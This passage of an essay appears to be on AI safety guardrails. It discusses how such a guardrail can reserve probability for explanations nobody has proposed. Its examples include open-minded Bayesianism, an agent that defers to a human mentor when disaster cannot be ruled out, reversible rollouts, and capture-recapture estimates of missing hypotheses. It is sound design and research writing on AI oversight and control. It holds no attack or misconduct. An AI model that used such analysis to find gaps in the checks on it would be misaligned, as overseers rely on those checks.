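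The lithium-7 explanation would have been an ideal example of a missing rival, but it is false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024) in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. It is true that nobody had studied the reaction in detail before the test, although physicists already knew enough about lithium-7 to expect it. But when Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work, recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A second weapons laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

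The designers' calculations were missing something, and when people later looked for it, many settled on a wrong explanation that fitted the known facts. A safety margin for three times the predicted yield would have covered the error whatever its cause. A guardrail could have a similar margin if it reserved some probability for explanations nobody has proposed, but it is difficult to decide how much to reserve.

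### How often scientists have missed alternatives

Some philosophers argue that every theory has rivals that no possible evidence could rule out. For example, Newton's physics predicts the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two objections that Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised to this argument in 1991. First, new instruments and background knowledge can allow scientists to distinguish theories that they previously couldn't. Second, even if two theories predict the same observations, one may have better support, for instance because it follows from a broader theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

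The philosopher Kyle Stanford agrees that nobody has shown that all theories have permanent rivals of this kind, but his argument needs only temporary ones. When Aristotle's mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet thought of. When Descartes's was dominant, the evidence also supported Newton's, and when Newton's was dominant, it also supported the theories that succeeded it. Stanford argues that this has happened in nearly every field, so today's best theories probably have well-supported alternatives that nobody has imagined.

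Most philosophers of science are unwilling to give up a theory just because a rival might exist. Philip Kitcher answers that anyone who has a rival explanation should produce it, and scientists will then consider whether it is a serious threat.

Kitcher's policy is sensible for beliefs that scientists can revise later, but a guardrail that waits for someone to produce a rival may approve an irreversible action in the meantime. Laudan and Leplin's first point has the same problem, since a future instrument cannot help with today's decision. Their second point is more useful because a guardrail can draw on outside knowledge, just as we use what we know from outside the weather records to prefer "weather drives the barometer" to its reverse.

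Stanford's historical examples are a good reason to keep some probability for explanations nobody has proposed, but they don't determine how much. The examples are fundamental theories, and replacing one often changes few practical decisions. Engineers can still design bridges with Newton's mechanics because Einstein's gives almost the same answer.

### Adding "none of the above" to the list

Philosophers call the hypothesis "none of the above" the catch-all. It is awkward to use because Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's probability according to the probability the hypothesis gives to the data, and "none of the above" does not give one. Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces an exchange about this between the statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley. Barnard objected that we can compute probabilities for the data only from well-defined hypotheses. Lindley replied that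 a posterior covers only the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if someone has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, we can bring it in.

The standard rules don't say how to add a new hypothesis. A hypothesis that was not on the list had a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) adds a rule for this as part of an approach called open-minded Bayesianism. The catch-all, which stands for every explanation not yet proposed, starts with an unspecified probability. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it takes its prior from the catch-all, as if it had been listed from the start, and the system then scores it on all the data collected so far. The odds between the older hypotheses stay the same.

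In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a good kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, for a bad one. If she started with even odds, she should now be 99.99997% sure the kitchen is bad.

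But five positives are very unlikely even in a bad kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses the same prior, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a bad kitchen. She had been nearly certain only because she had considered just two hypotheses.

The same method works less well for the two-variable example. Suppose B is a guardrail's only named hypothesis, and after 10,000 readings someone proposes A. The guardrail takes a prior for A from the catch-all, say 1%, and scores A on the log. A and B fit the log equally well, so A stays at whatever prior someone chose. The inspector reconsidered because her results were so improbable under both hypotheses, but this log looks exactly as B predicts, so nothing in it would have prompted anyone to propose A.

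Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give the catch-all a definite probability because it has no content to compare with the other hypotheses. They accept that all the resulting probabilities are then conditional on the truth being among the named hypotheses. For a guardrail, a risk of 2.3% would therefore mean 2.3% if the true hypothesis is one of those named. Stating that condition is more honest, but it leaves the guardrail without an overall risk to compare with its threshold.

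### Too much credit for fitting the past

Scoring new hypotheses on old data is also risky because people can design a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen. Suppose a coin is fair and the system's list includes that hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence and will now favour heads. A fair coin had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sequence. Even if the new hypothesis starts out a thousandth as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, it ends up about 1,000 times as probable.

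Later tosses will discredit a false hypothesis that fits a coin's past tosses, but by then someone may have proposed another. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that an endless stream of such proposals can stop a system's predictions from converging on the right values, even though the true hypothesis was on the list all along. If the proposals eventually stop, the predictions converge.

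One remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past observations. The system acts as if the new hypothesis had assigned the old data the same probability as the system itself did, so only later data can favour it. The system also limits the total prior probability available to new hypotheses. With these two rules, its predictions of the next observation converge on the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

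This protection makes the system slower to accept good ideas. Under the new rule, the food inspector's five positives would not count in favour of the contaminated-strips explanation, which would start with a probability of one third. Each further positive would multiply the odds against a bad kitchen by five, so two more would raise them to 12.5 to 1.

The choice of rule makes no difference for A and B. A actually gave the old data the same probability as a system that held only B, so it keeps its prior either way. The convergence result does not help either, because it concerns predictions of the next observation, and A and B already agree on those.

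The philosopher John Earman had the opposite worry, that as the catch-all shrank, each new theory would start with less probability, until new theories had no real chance. Suppose the catch-all starts with 10% and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains. The tenth gets about 0.01%. If it fits the data much better than the others, its probability can rise quickly. But if it fits only equally well, as A and B do, its probability stays at that level, and the guardrail won't act on its warning because the hypothesis was proposed late.

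### Why more data do not shrink the reserve

Data lower the probability of some hypotheses in the reserve but not others. Suppose the reserve starts at 10%, split evenly between hypotheses that fit the log badly and rivals that fit it as well as the held hypotheses do. A long log eliminates the badly fitting ones, leaving the rivals with 5% out of the remaining 95%, or 5.3%. The reserve then stays at 5.3% however many readings are added, because the rivals and the held hypotheses predict them equally well, just as A and B do.

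*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a version of this for an agent that acts in the world. For any event that has never happened, there is a hypothesis that matches the true one exactly until the event occurs and then predicts disaster. The ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities stays constant until the event occurs, so a long history of safe operation doesn't make the disaster hypothesis any less likely relative to the true one.

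Experiments can reduce part of the probability kept for unproposed hypotheses. Setting X to 0.5 fifty times and seeing nothing unusual would rule out those that predict something unusual at 0.5, but it would not reduce the probability of those that predict something unusual only at 3.

### How the reserve changes a decision

Suppose the guardrail's own hypotheses put the risk of setting X to 3 at 2.3%. If the reserve has probability r, and h is the risk of harm when the truth lies in the reserve, the overall risk is

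(1 − r) × 2.3% + r × h.

The cautious choice is to set h to 100%. With a 5% threshold, the guardrail then blocks the action if r is above (5 − 2.3)/(100 − 2.3), or about 2.8%. Less pessimistic assumptions allow a larger reserve:

| Risk of harm if the truth lies in the reserve | Reserve above which the guardrail blocks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 25% | 12% |
| 10% | 35% |

In the first section, the guardrail starts to block at a prior for A of 3.8%. That threshold comes from the same formula with h at 75%.

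The reserve can easily make a guardrail useless. If r is just above 5% and h is 100%, the guardrail blocks every action, including those that carry no risk of harm under its own hypotheses. Doing nothing would also count as too dangerous. Comparing action with inaction does not help if both have the same reserve and the same worst case, because the reserve then adds the same amount of risk to each.

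It makes more sense to vary h with the action. If the future resembles the past, the log shows that leaving X alone carries a risk of about 2.3%, and any unproposed hypothesis that fits the log must reproduce that figure. The log doesn't constrain the risk of setting X to 3 in this way. If h is 100% for the new action only, acting raises the log-odds of harm by about 0.37 with a reserve of 1%, and by about 1.8 with a reserve of 10%. The guardrail would then be stricter with unfamiliar actions, as it should be, but designers would need a way to measure familiarity, which would raise all the problems of choosing variables described earlier.

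A worst-case reserve can also make an action look safer when someone finds a specific way for it to cause harm. Suppose the reserve is 2.5%, which puts the overall risk at 4.7%. When someone proposes A, the guardrail moves 2 percentage points from the reserve to A. The overall risk then falls to 4.2%, because A predicts harm 75% of the time, while the reserve assumes harm always occurs. To avoid this, designers would have to reconsider the size of the reserve whenever someone found a dangerous rival, since the discovery suggests that the earlier search was not thorough.

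A guardrail could also report the break-even figure instead of choosing a reserve. Its operators would then have to judge whether the chance of a missing, harmful explanation is below 2.8%, as it must be for the action to be acceptable. This fits Wenmackers and Romeijn's view that the catch-all has no definite probability, but it is practical only when people have time to review the decision.

### Asking a mentor

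Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that defers to a mentor, such as a human expert, when it cannot rule out disaster. It adds hypotheses to a set, from most to least probable under its posterior, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any hypothesis in the set and chooses the plan with the highest score. It lets the mentor choose instead if it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or if every plan could end with no reward.

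The alarming hypotheses that make an unrestricted search useless are what protect this agent. For any unprecedented event, the agent's class contains the hypothesis that disaster follows. If β is high enough, the agent keeps that hypothesis, so it will either avoid the event or leave the choice to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

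where w is the prior of the true hypothesis and c is the prior of the alarming hypothesis divided by w. The designers don't have to know what the event is or why it would be harmful.

β has to be extremely high. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the probability below 5% requires β to be at least 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise the probability of the true hypothesis before the agent takes over. If that probability reaches 50%, β can be as low as 99.9975%. But c depends on how hard the event is to describe, so a fixed β gives less protection against complicated events than against simple ones.

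Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can even outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two options, and one gives twice as much reward as the other, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

These results assume realizability and use a class of hypotheses too broad for anyone to run the agent in practice. They also leave open how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. And they depend on the mentor, who may lack the same explanation. Suppose the agent lets a mentor who believes B decide whether to set X to 3. The mentor goes ahead, and even if A is true, there is a 25% chance that no harm follows. If none does, setting X to 3 now has a precedent, so the guarantee no longer covers it, although the next attempt is as dangerous as the first.

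### Steps that operators can undo

Another way to allow actions despite a large reserve is to reduce the harm in the worst case. If operators could detect and reverse nine out of ten harmful results in time, h would fall from 100% to 10%, and the guardrail could allow the action with a reserve of up to 35%. For example, a company might release an agent's code to a few users first and keep the old version ready. It would not have to know in advance what could go wrong, as long as it could notice the problem and restore the old version.

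The claim that a step is reversible is a prediction, and it can be wrong if the true explanation is one nobody has proposed. The harm may appear only after it is too late to reverse the step, or it may affect something nobody is monitoring. A company can withdraw faulty code but not the private data the code has already leaked. It would be safer to count a step as reversible only if operators have reversed similar steps, and to start with steps whose effects appear quickly.

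### Can anyone estimate what is missing?

Designers could use earlier surprises as a guide. They could look at the first time an agent took each new kind of action and count how often the result had an explanation that nobody had proposed. If this never happened in 106 such cases, they could be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.8%. Unlike another 106 readings of X and Y, this would be evidence about how much probability to reserve. But it assumes that the next new action resembles the earlier ones, which becomes less plausible as an agent proposes more unusual actions.

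The philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger set out the no-alternatives argument in 2015. They argued that if scientists try hard to find an alternative to a theory and fail, this makes it more likely that few alternatives exist, and so that the theory is right. They recognised that scientists might fail because the problem is too hard for them, but proved that, under certain assumptions, the failure still supports the theory. The proof doesn't establish how strongly the failure supports it.

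For a guardrail, the amount is what matters. Suppose the reserve is 10%, and s is the probability that a search would find the true explanation if it lay there. After a search finds nothing, the reserve is

0.1 × (1 − s) / [0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9].

If s is 80%, the reserve falls to 2.2% and the guardrail can approve the action even with h at 100%, but if s is 50%, the reserve falls only to 5.3% and the guardrail still blocks the action. The decision changes at an s of about 74%. Designers could try to measure s by deleting known explanations from the guardrail's list and checking how often a search recovers them. But an AI system may recover a known explanation because it has read about it, so its success rate would probably be lower for explanations that nobody has written down.

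Ecologists estimate how many fish they have not seen by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for hypotheses. Suppose two separate generators, which could be AI systems or teams of people, list explanations that fit the log. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 12 in common. The first found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%, which suggests that it finds about 80% of all the explanations that fit. The total would then be 20/0.8 = 25. Together the generators found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23, so about two are missing.

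Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate of the total has a standard error of about two, so the number missing could easily be zero or five. The number of missing hypotheses also doesn't determine their probability. If all 25 hypotheses were equally plausible, the two missing ones would have 8% between them, enough to block the action if both predicted certain harm. If only a quarter of that 8% belonged to hypotheses that predicted certain harm and the rest gave the same risk as B, the overall risk would be about 4.2% and the guardrail would allow the action.

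A more serious problem is that the method assumes the generators miss explanations independently. Suppose there are really 50 explanations and neither generator can produce 25 of them, perhaps because both treat X as only a gauge. Their lists could have 20 and 15 entries, with 12 in common. The method would still estimate that two explanations are missing, when the true number is 27.

Even partial blind spots can make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 explanations, and each generator has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each finds 45, with 32.5 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 62, which implies that about five are missing, when more than 42 are. Two AI systems trained on much the same text are likely to find the same explanations easy, so their agreement would make the list look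 more complete than it is. Generators with different training or expertise should give a better estimate, though probably still too low. A guardrail could therefore treat a high estimate of missing explanations as a reason to block an action, but a low estimate is much weaker grounds for approving it.
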